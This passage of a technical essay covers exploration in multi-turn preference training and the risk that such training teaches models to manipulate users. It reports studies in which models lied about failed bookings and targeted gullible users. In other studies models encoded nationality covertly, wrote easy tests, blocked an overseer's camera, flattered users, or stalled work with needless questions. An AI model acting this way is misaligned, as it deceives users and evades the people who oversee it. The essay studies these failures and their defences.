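Every task in the DeepMind experiment also called for a single response to a single prompt. Asghari and colleagues leave multi-turn dialogue and agents to future work. For these, they suggest adding a model of expected future reward, as in Marklund and Van Roy's account of how people judge unfinished runs.

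## What stops exploration methods from working over many turns?

Over several turns, a good strategy can be very rare even when each of its moves is fairly common. Suppose a support conversation succeeds only if the model makes five particular moves in order, and it makes each one time in ten. It will then make all five in one conversation in 100,000. If a judge could recognise each right move as soon as it appeared, and the model could resume from there, the model would need about ten tries per move, or 50 in all.

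The figure of 50 depends on the judge being able to tell whether a move is right before seeing how the conversation ends. A judge who is right 95% of the time at each step gets all five steps right 77% of the time, but one who is right 75% of the time does so only 24% of the time. The figure also depends on being able to reset the conversation, and on the user reacting to the same move in the same way each time.

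Resetting a conversation to an earlier turn helps little unless someone can recognize a good early move. Even after the right first move, the model makes the other four correctly only once in 10,000 tries, so someone who judged first moves only by how conversations ended would need about that many conversations starting from the right one to see a single success.

Coverage gets worse at the same rate. A policy that always makes all five right moves makes each one ten times as often as the reference policy, but it produces the whole sequence 100,000 times as often. With ten moves, the ratio is ten billion. Improvements compound too, so a model that made each of the five half the time would complete the sequence in one conversation in 32.

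### Few labels but many samples

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count two costs separately: how many responses a judge must score, and how many the model must generate. They study policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta},$$

where $\phi$ describes a response by $d$ numbers, called features, and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. This is like training only the last layer of a language model. Let $C$ be the coverage ratio $C(\pi)$ of the best policy.

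For these policies, XPO needs a number of labels that does not depend on $C$. The number of generated responses is another matter. With scores in a range of 1, Foster and colleagues prove that some problems force any algorithm either to have at least an eighth of all possible responses scored, or to generate at least on the order of

$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C\big\}$$

responses. In these problems, one response is good and no other response gives any hint of what it is. An algorithm can keep sampling from the reference policy until the good response turns up, which takes about $C$ attempts. Or it can try different weights $\theta$ in the hope of finding a policy that favours the good response, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially with $d$.

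This is a worst case, and the bound is not always large. With 4,096 features, the width of the last layer in Llama-3-8B, it is at most about 3,000 for any $\beta$, ignoring a constant factor. In real conversations, a strategy with four of the five right moves may also do better than one with none, which would guide the search. But the theorem rules out a general method that finds rare responses with both few labels and little computation.

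### SpannerSampling

The algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, SpannerSampling, needs few labels and generates a number of responses that grows with $C$, as the lower bound says it must. It works as follows:

1. For each prompt, generate many pairs of responses from the reference policy. Compare the difference in each pair's features with the differences in the pairs kept so far.
2. When a pair differs in a sufficiently new way, have the judge score it, keep it and move to the next prompt.
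3. Fit an estimate of the reward to all the scores so far.
4. Generate one response from the reference policy, and another from the reference policy reweighted by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward. Have the judge score both, then return to step 3.

The test in step 2 uses the same kind of formula as DEPO's bonus. Pairs can differ in only $d$ directions, so the number that pass the test stays bounded however many the model generates. Developers can therefore search further by using more computation, without asking the judge for more labels.

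Step 4 uses rejection sampling, in which the model generates a response from the reference policy, accepts it with a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, and tries again if the response is rejected. A wrong reward estimate could favour responses far rarer than any the best policy needs, and sampling might then take an extremely long time. To prevent this, the algorithm treats the estimated reward as zero for pairs too unlike those it has kept.

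The finished policy also uses rejection sampling, so each answer takes on the order of $C$ attempts. If the best policy relies on a one-in-100,000 strategy, users must wait for roughly 100,000 candidates per answer, and the settings in the proof multiply that by several hundred. Developers could train a model to imitate the accepted answers, but the theorem does not cover that step.

The number of labels also depends on how many features there are. For scores in a range of 1 and a permitted shortfall of $\varepsilon$, it is on the order of

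$$\frac{d^2}{\beta\,\min\{\varepsilon,\beta\}},$$

leaving out logarithms. With $\beta=\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 10,000 for ten features and 1.7 billion for 4,096. Using preferences in place of numerical scores changes only how the algorithm fits the reward, but it adds a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores.

### Why a better training loss is not enough

Foster and colleagues prove that no method that explores only by changing the training loss, as XPO does, can keep both the number of labels it needs and its running time within reasonable limits on every problem. This holds even if the running time may grow with $e^{1/\beta}$, the worst possible value of $C$. The result covers every algorithm that sends the judge responses sampled from policies of the form above, including any algorithm that picks its next policy by minimising a loss over such policies.

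The proof encodes a hard logic problem as an exploration problem. Each response represents one clause of a logical formula, and the weights $\theta$ assign true or false to each variable. Unless that assignment satisfies many of the clauses, the policy nearly always gives an empty response, which provides no information. To explore, the algorithm would have to solve the logic problem, which takes too long if the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, is true. SpannerSampling avoids this difficulty because it screens responses after generating them, so the responses it sends to the judge do not follow the distribution of any policy of that form.

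Developers can still run XPO by approximately minimising its loss, which is how it achieved its small gains over online DPO. But the theorem means they have no guarantee of getting close enough to the minimum for XPO to reduce the number of labels they need.

### Exploring one step at a time

Foster and colleagues also show when a search can proceed in steps, as in the example with 50 tries. Their method, MultiTurnSpannerSampling (MTSS), replaces $C$ with the largest ratio at any single step:

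$$C_{\text{step}}=\max_{h,\,s_h,\,a_h}\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}.$$

In the five-move example, this is 10 instead of 100,000.

MTSS keeps a set of informative situation-action pairs for each step. For each pair, it resets to the situation and plays two runs to the end, one starting with the pair's action and the other with a fixed comparison action. The difference in their results, adjusted for the KL penalty, estimates the difference in Q-values, much as in REFUEL. MTSS fits these estimates from the last step back to the first, looks for pairs whose features are still unfamiliar, adds them to the set and repeats.

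MTSS assumes that, at every step, the difference between the Q-values of two actions is a weighted sum of known features, so nobody has to recognise a good move on sight. The features of an early message must therefore show how much it will help later. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which this assumption fails even though the rewards are a weighted sum of features. Two first tokens have identical features in the model, but only one leads to the best ending. The best policy almost always reaches that ending, while a policy that chooses step by step from those features reaches it at most half the time.

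"Multi-turn" in the main result refers to steps within one generated sequence, such as tokens or the lemmas of a proof. No other speaker replies between these steps, and a reset means giving the model the same opening text again. An appendix extends the theorem to random replies with unknown probabilities, provided that the algorithm can return to any situation it has already seen, which is possible with a simulated user but not with a real person.

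The table summarises the theory for policies of this form.

| Method | Labels needed | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Can grow with $C$ | Two responses per comparison |
| XPO | Independent of $C$ | No efficient method in general |
| SpannerSampling | Independent of $C$ | Grows with $C$ |
| MTSS | Independent of $C$ | Grows with $C_{\text{step}}$ |

Foster and colleagues call the MTSS result a proof of concept, since its other costs are much higher than SpannerSampling's.

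### When the other speaker's replies are random

XPO's guarantee requires deterministic replies, though the rule that produces them can be unknown. Xie and colleagues need this condition because XPO, like multi-turn DPO, leaves out the luck term. With random replies, this omission would also distort XPO's exploration, because it would treat a conversation that went well by luck as evidence of a better strategy.

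Xie and colleagues also expect DPO-based methods to need coverage of whole runs, while ordinary reinforcement learning needs coverage only of individual pairs of situation and action. A website with 20 pages and ten links per page has 200 combinations of page and link, but 100,000 five-click routes from the home page. The difference disappears when the situation is defined as the whole transcript, because every route then leads to a different situation.

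The idealised algorithm with which Xiong and colleagues handle random replies needs no resets. In each round, its main policy $\pi_t^1$ is the best one under the current estimates, and an exploration policy $\pi_t^2$ holds the conversation that would be most informative to compare with it:

$$\pi_t^2=\arg\max_{\pi}\max_{\tilde u,\tilde P}\Big\{\underbrace{\big[\tilde u(\pi)-\tilde u(\pi_t^1)\big]-\big[\hat u(\pi)-\hat u(\pi_t^1)\big]}_{\text{uncertainty about the judge}}+\underbrace{\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tilde P}\big[\hat V(s_{h+1})-\hat{\mathbb{E}}[\hat V(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,a_h]\big]}_{\text{uncertainty about the replies}}\Big\}.$$

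Here $\hat u$ is the estimated score, averaged over a policy's conversations, and $\hat V$ is the estimated value of a situation. The average $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ uses the estimated reply probabilities. The alternatives $\tilde u$ and $\tilde P$ range over all judges and users that fit the data almost as well as the estimates do.

If the data contain few clarifying questions, they may fit both a model in which most users answer such questions and one in which most users leave. The two models assign different values to asking. The exploration policy asks, and whether users reply shows which model is wrong.

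For many kinds of problem, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt T$. The bound does not depend on the reference policy's coverage, but it includes a factor of $2+e^{B}+e^{-B}$, where $B$ is the range of the scores. This factor is about 5 when $B=1$ and 150 when $B=5$. The bound also assumes that the true user is among the candidates, which is a strong assumption about people.

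The main obstacle is computation, because choosing $\pi_t^2$ means searching over all policies, all plausible judges and all plausible users at once. Xiong and colleagues therefore list simpler substitutes that developers use in practice:

- sampling from several versions of the model, saved at different points in training;
- adjusting the temperature to balance variety against quality;
- generating several responses and pairing the best with the worst.

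Their own experiments used the first method, taking 20 of the 30 attempts at each maths problem from the latest model and ten from the previous iteration's model. These methods add variety without measuring what remains unknown about the judge or the replies. Each iteration started with about 20,000 problems but gave 15,000 to 20,000 training pairs, because some problems had no correct attempt. Better exploration would help most on those problems. Thirty attempts would have only a 0.03% chance of finding the five-move strategy.

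Even a crude way of adding variety, such as raising the temperature, can help more over many turns than over one. If a higher temperature doubled the chance of each of the five moves, the whole strategy would appear 32 times as often, or once in about 3,000 conversations. But a higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely on all the other turns.

### Agents that repeat themselves

In many agent tasks, a failed action changes nothing, so the agent can try something else and get some of the benefit of a reset within a single run. If a task requires five correct moves and wrong moves don't undo progress, an agent with 50 steps and a 10% chance of making the right move at each step would finish 57% of the time. But an agent that keeps repeating its first wrong action for a move gets only one real attempt at each move, and its chance of finishing falls to one in 100,000.

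*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that trained agents often repeat themselves. In one example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, an agent repeats an invalid action until it runs out of steps. In another, an agent goes back and forth between the fridge and the microwave. An agent trained with GiGPO repeated an earlier action or observation in 45% of its steps.

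Two 2025 studies, RAGEN and EPO, address related failures. RAGEN describes an "Echo Trap" in multi-turn training, which Dupty and colleagues summarise as resulting from sharp changes in reward variance and spikes in the gradient. Low reward variance is a problem for methods such as GRPO, because runs that all earn the same reward don't show which was better. To remedy the trap, RAGEN filters the runs used for training and adds a critic. EPO instead works on entropy, the randomness of the agent's choices. It adds a term for entropy over whole runs and smooths changes in entropy during training, which improved results on ALFWorld and on the science tasks of ScienceWorld.

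More random actions do not always lead to new situations, however. An agent can try ten different invalid actions and get the same error message each time. Dupty and colleagues therefore look at what the agent observes. Their method subtracts a small amount $\gamma$ from the reward whenever an observation exactly matches an earlier one in the same run. Over a run with $L$ observations, the total penalty is

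$$\gamma\,\big(L-\text{number of distinct observations}\big).$$

The penalty $\gamma$ for each repeated observation is one fortieth of the reward for success, so 20 repeats cancel half of that reward. New observations earn no reward, so an agent gains nothing by wandering. If every invalid action produces the same message, each one after the first incurs the penalty, so the agent learns to avoid invalid actions in general.

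To test the penalty, Dupty and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO for 100 steps, with and without it. These are the results in 128 ALFWorld runs in unfamiliar rooms:

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeat an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Distinct locations visited | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Runs in which the agent finds the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |
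| Invalid actions after the first, per run | 10.1 | 5.1 |

The agent with the penalty also completed considerably more tasks. It pulled ahead only after the first 50 training steps, when it was already exploring more widely, as we would expect if wider exploration caused the gain.

After 300 training steps, the method succeeded on 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.3% of WebShop tasks, 3.4 and 11.2 points higher than ProxMO with a model of the same size. Dupty and colleagues also retrained GiGPO themselves. Their agent scored 95.3% in familiar rooms and 94.5% in unfamiliar ones, compared with 89.1% and 82.8% for GiGPO. The gap in unfamiliar rooms is about three standard errors, but the comparison uses only one trained model per method.

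The gain on WebShop is harder to explain. Repeated steps made up 40.8% of the total there, barely less than GiGPO's 43.3%, and only the ALFWorld experiments compared results with and without the penalty. Some of the gain may therefore come from other differences in training.

The penalty also does not indicate where an agent should look. The GiGPO agent was mostly repeating itself when it failed, while the agent trained with the penalty kept reaching new situations until it ran out of steps. Dupty and colleagues add that larger models may get stuck less often even without the penalty, and that exact matching suits environments with fixed wording.

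### What would change with preferences?

Exact matching would work badly for detecting repetition in conversation. Most user messages never recur word for word, so a model could ask the same question five times without a penalty if the user phrased each answer differently. Exact matching would also penalise the model when a user answers "yes" to two different, useful questions. A measure of similar meaning would catch more real repetition, but it would also penalise a model for checking that it had understood. A judge who reads the whole conversation may already mark the model down for repetition, so the penalty could count the same fault twice.

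Preference learning also requires learning the judge's standards, which new observations may not reveal. In ALFWorld, the agent has to discover how the environment works, but a program checks whether it succeeded. A conversation can provide plenty of new information about the user without showing developers anything new about what the judge likes. The exploration policy of Xiong and colleagues accounts for uncertainty about both the environment and the judge, but nobody can compute it for a language model. A rough substitute would be to train several reward models on whole conversations and look for continuations on which they disagree, as Asghari and colleagues did for single responses.

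Random replies complicate comparisons between conversations. Suppose a bold opening leads to a score of 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise, while a cautious opening always leads to 1. The bold opening's average score is twice as high, but under the Bradley-Terry model it wins only 41.5% of comparisons against the cautious one. Methods such as MTSS, which need differences in average score, therefore cannot use win rates in place of scores. They would first have to fit a reward model to whole conversations, and that model would be least reliable on the unusual conversations that exploration is meant to find.

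None of these four works tests directed exploration with preferences between whole conversations. Exploring turn by turn could help a lot, if the model can do it. Sampling sixteen complete conversations would produce the five-move strategy at least once about 0.016% of the time. Sampling sixteen candidate messages at each turn, and choosing the right one whenever it appeared, would produce it 36% of the time. But a method would have to choose each message without knowing how the conversation would end.

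## Should a model be trained to steer whole conversations with people?

A search for rare strategies that lead to a good ending can also find ways to change the person who judges the ending. Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight and the booking tool fails. The assistant can admit this and disappoint the user, pretend that the booking went through, or raise doubts about the trip until the user no longer wants to go. If the final score is the user's rating, pretending or raising doubts may score higher than admitting the failure.

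Multi-turn training has no built-in way to distinguish helping a user from influencing them. The Q-value of a message rises whether the message solves the user's problem or lowers their standards. Longer conversations give the model more opportunities to influence the user, because an early message can make them more receptive to a later one.

Exploration makes such strategies easier to find. A model trained to be honest seldom lies about bookings, so an exploration bonus favours lying because it is unfamiliar. Suppose the model lies in one booking conversation in 10,000, and lying raises the rating by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the formula for the best policy, training would raise the share of these conversations in which the model lies to 1.5% with $\beta = 0.1$ and to 69% with $\beta = 0.05$.

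### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the worry using language models that played the users and rated the replies. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had it handle therapy-like talks, failed bookings, requests for advice about a risky action, and political questions. In each round, they marked especially good conversations as thumbs-up and especially bad ones as thumbs-down, then trained the model on them with KTO.

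Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted approval for them, lied about bookings, left out the dangers of risky actions and agreed with extreme political views. This behaviour emerged without an exploration bonus because ordinary sampling produced enough variation for KTO.

The team then made most of the therapy users hard to manipulate. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users while behaving properly with everyone else. The descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible, but the result held without that hint.

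The formula for the best policy suggests why so small a group is enough. It applies to each situation separately, so it doesn't depend on the share of gullible users. If harmful encouragement scores 0.5 higher with a gullible user, then with $\beta = 0.1$ its odds with that user rise about 148-fold, whether such users make up 2% of the population or all of it. A small share slows the learning but doesn't prevent it. It also makes the change hard to see in the average rating, because a gain of 0.5 among 2% of users raises that average by just 0.01.

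Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even at 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on safety benchmarks. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, though no version of the filter was best everywhere. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Scores on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often did not change after harmful training, and never changed when only 2% of users were gullible.

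These simulated users rewarded harm because the researchers designed them to, so the experiment does not show how many real people would. It also provides little evidence about long conversations, because the model wrote only one or two messages in each. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and did not make the harm significantly worse. They expect, but did not show, that better long-horizon methods would make manipulation more effective.

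### What real users reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model partly on heart reactions from people using Meta's chatbot. A reward model learned to predict which replies would earn a heart, and the team gave its score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions.

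The highest weight on hearts raised their rate by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, while helpfulness fell by 16%. People often leave a heart at the end of a friendly exchange, and the model learned to say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said it at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often. Saying goodbye to get hearts is a clumsy trick rather than manipulation, but hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be easiest to influence.

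A more serious case was an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, so its account does not show how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

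Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, adds that the winning version in these trials brought users back more often. Return visits are a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, but the sycophantic model did better on them too. Rewarding a model over a longer period therefore doesn't make the reward safer if a dependent user counts as a success.

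*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Approval was well below average where the transcript showed that users had already acted against their own values, often with regret, but it stayed above average where they had come to believe something false. A user's rating of a whole conversation can thus catch a harm only if the user notices it before giving the rating.

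Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the kind used to train assistants. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each of 360 prompts written to invite harmful deference. Choosing from more replies neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of chosen replies that encouraged deference. That is better than expected from raw user ratings, but it means ordinary preference training may not remove the problem.

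### Approval instead of outcomes

One proposal is to stop rewarding the model for what happens later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action by the rewards that follow it, while MONA uses just two terms:

$$\text{ordinary: } \max_{a_h}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge h} r_k\Big], \qquad \text{MONA: } \max_{a_h}\,\big[r^I(s_h,a_h) + r^A(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

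Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, given without seeing the consequences. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer finds sensible. If an early message makes the user more receptive to a later request, the reward for the later request is not credited to the early message. The overseer would have to approve of influencing the user in this way for training to reinforce it.

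Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small environments, using the same rewards for both:

- Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.
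- The same model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, making the same finances sound worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
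- In a grid world, a simple agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one, as intended.

In the loan experiment, the hidden use of nationality returned when the team calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. REFUEL and CollabLLM score a message in much the same way, by simulating the rest of the conversation. Farquhar and colleagues warn that using such simulated outcomes gives up most of MONA's safety benefit.

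### What would a model have to give up?

The main objection to MONA is that no overseer would foresee some of the best strategies. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They still expect that MONA could produce superhuman performance, because recognising a good plan is easier than inventing one. In 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, whose failures people could usually detect and correct.

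The Education Dialogue experiment gives a rough idea of how much performance is lost when a model isn't trained on whole conversations. Its single-turn baseline, which relied on Gemini's predictions, is close to MONA, and the larger model did much better when trained on finished conversations. However, some of that gain could come from pleasing the AI judge, and the experiment cannot separate better teaching from better steering.

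For most conversations with people, avoiding this kind of training seems worth the lost performance. In Go, the rules define winning, so a winning move is good even if it baffles people. But when a message changes someone's mind and no informed overseer can explain why it works, it may well be manipulation. This risk is smaller in tasks whose result does not depend on the user's opinion. If the reward is whether the code runs or the flight is actually booked, the model gains much less from changing how the user feels.

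Overseers will also misjudge some useful habits. For example, they may undervalue clarifying questions if they do not know how well the model uses the answers. Showing them how earlier conversations ended would improve their forecasts, but outcomes would then influence their judgments again, and they could mistake a trick that had worked on users for good practice.

MONA does not address manipulation within a single message, since flattery or a lie about a booking can earn immediate approval. Of the four settings in Williams and colleagues' experiment, MONA best fits the one in which the model gave advice about risky actions and gained from ratings that came after the user had acted. The overseer must also be someone other than the user, because a MONA-trained model still has an incentive to influence whoever approves its current step.

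### How much do repeated conversations change people's views?

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people who used a custom chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The rest received no persuasion.

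The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point of support for a specific proposal. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert chatbot had few openings to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and never with 40% of its users. This does not fully explain the small effect, since people whose earlier chats had offered more openings received over twice as many covert arguments as those whose chats had offered few, and were no more persuaded.

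Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it. This commercial disadvantage is good news for anyone worried about a company secretly changing a chatbot's instructions.

It is weaker evidence about training, because the chatbot followed a fixed instruction to make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. Nobody rewarded it for changing minds, so it could not learn which remarks persuaded which people. Multi-turn training could also teach a model to steer a conversation toward the subject, whereas this chatbot had to wait for an opening. The open conversations show how persuasive a model can be once the subject comes up.

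A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a vulnerable minority. A shift of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that 2% of people moved by 1.7 standard deviations and nobody else moved. The experiment measured views on one economic policy, not flattery, dependence or personal decisions. Velez and colleagues also cancelled a planned follow-up that would have shown whether the effects lasted.

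In one of their smaller tests, they took 437 messages to which the covert chatbot had replied with an argument about basic income, and generated new replies under the openly persuasive instruction. A reward model trained on preferences scored the covert reply higher in 80% of pairs where the new reply brought up basic income, but scored the two about the same where it did not. Training on such scores would therefore discourage blatant persuasion but might do little against subtle persuasion.

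### Exploring on people

When a developer explores in a live service, some users receive replies whose effects the developer does not yet know. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, described training its agent on live user interactions, with a new version every five hours. It prefers real users because simulated ones introduce errors. According to daily.dev, this training raised the share of the agent's edits that users kept by 2.3% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1%. But the agent also learned to put off difficult edits by asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Programmers can notice and report this sort of failure quickly, but someone seeking relationship advice may not.

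Random assignment also includes people who are too vulnerable to take part in an experiment. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations. At that rate, a test of a million conversations would include more than 3,000 such conversations. Developers could exclude them from exploration, but the classifiers that detect vulnerability make mistakes.

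Velez and colleagues' study is an example of how to obtain consent. Participants agreed in advance, knew they might encounter persuasive information, and were paid. The researchers also had instant alerts for unsafe exchanges. The warning may have made people more resistant to persuasion, but that is an acceptable drawback of asking for consent. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it planned to let users opt in to early testing of some updates. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception, even when trials with users look good. These steps help control who sees an experimental model and when, but they set no numerical limit on how far its replies may depart from those of a tested model.

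A KL penalty is a poor safety limit because it restrains an average and can still allow a large increase in one rare, harmful reply. A stricter rule would cap the ratio between the new policy $\pi$ and the tested policy $\pi_{\text{test}}$ over a whole conversation:

$$\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{test}}(a_h\mid s_h)} \le c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P_\pi(\text{harm}) \le c\,P_{\text{test}}(\text{harm}).$$

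The probabilities of the users' replies cancel, as they did in the KL divergence between whole conversations. With $c=2$, a harm that occurs in one in 10,000 conversations with the tested model can occur in at most two in 10,000 with the new one. The cap has to apply to the whole conversation, because a model that could double the probability of its reply at each of ten turns could make a conversation 1,024 times as likely. The guarantee also assumes that the users resemble those in the tests and that the tests measured the harm correctly.

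Such a cap would defeat most of the purpose of directed exploration. The five-move strategy from the last section, which occurs once in 100,000 conversations, could become only twice as common. Developers would have to search for rare strategies with simulated users, have people review the strategies the model finds, and test the acceptable ones on volunteers before raising the cap for everyone else.

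Some effects appear only after a conversation ends, so developers should also ask volunteers some weeks later whether they regret anything they did on the model's advice. Sharma and colleagues suggest building long-term outcomes like this into preference learning. Using these answers to decide whether to release a model would be safer than using them as a reward, because the model would have much less opportunity to learn to influence them. A developer that replaces its model every five hours would have to release models less often to wait for the answers.
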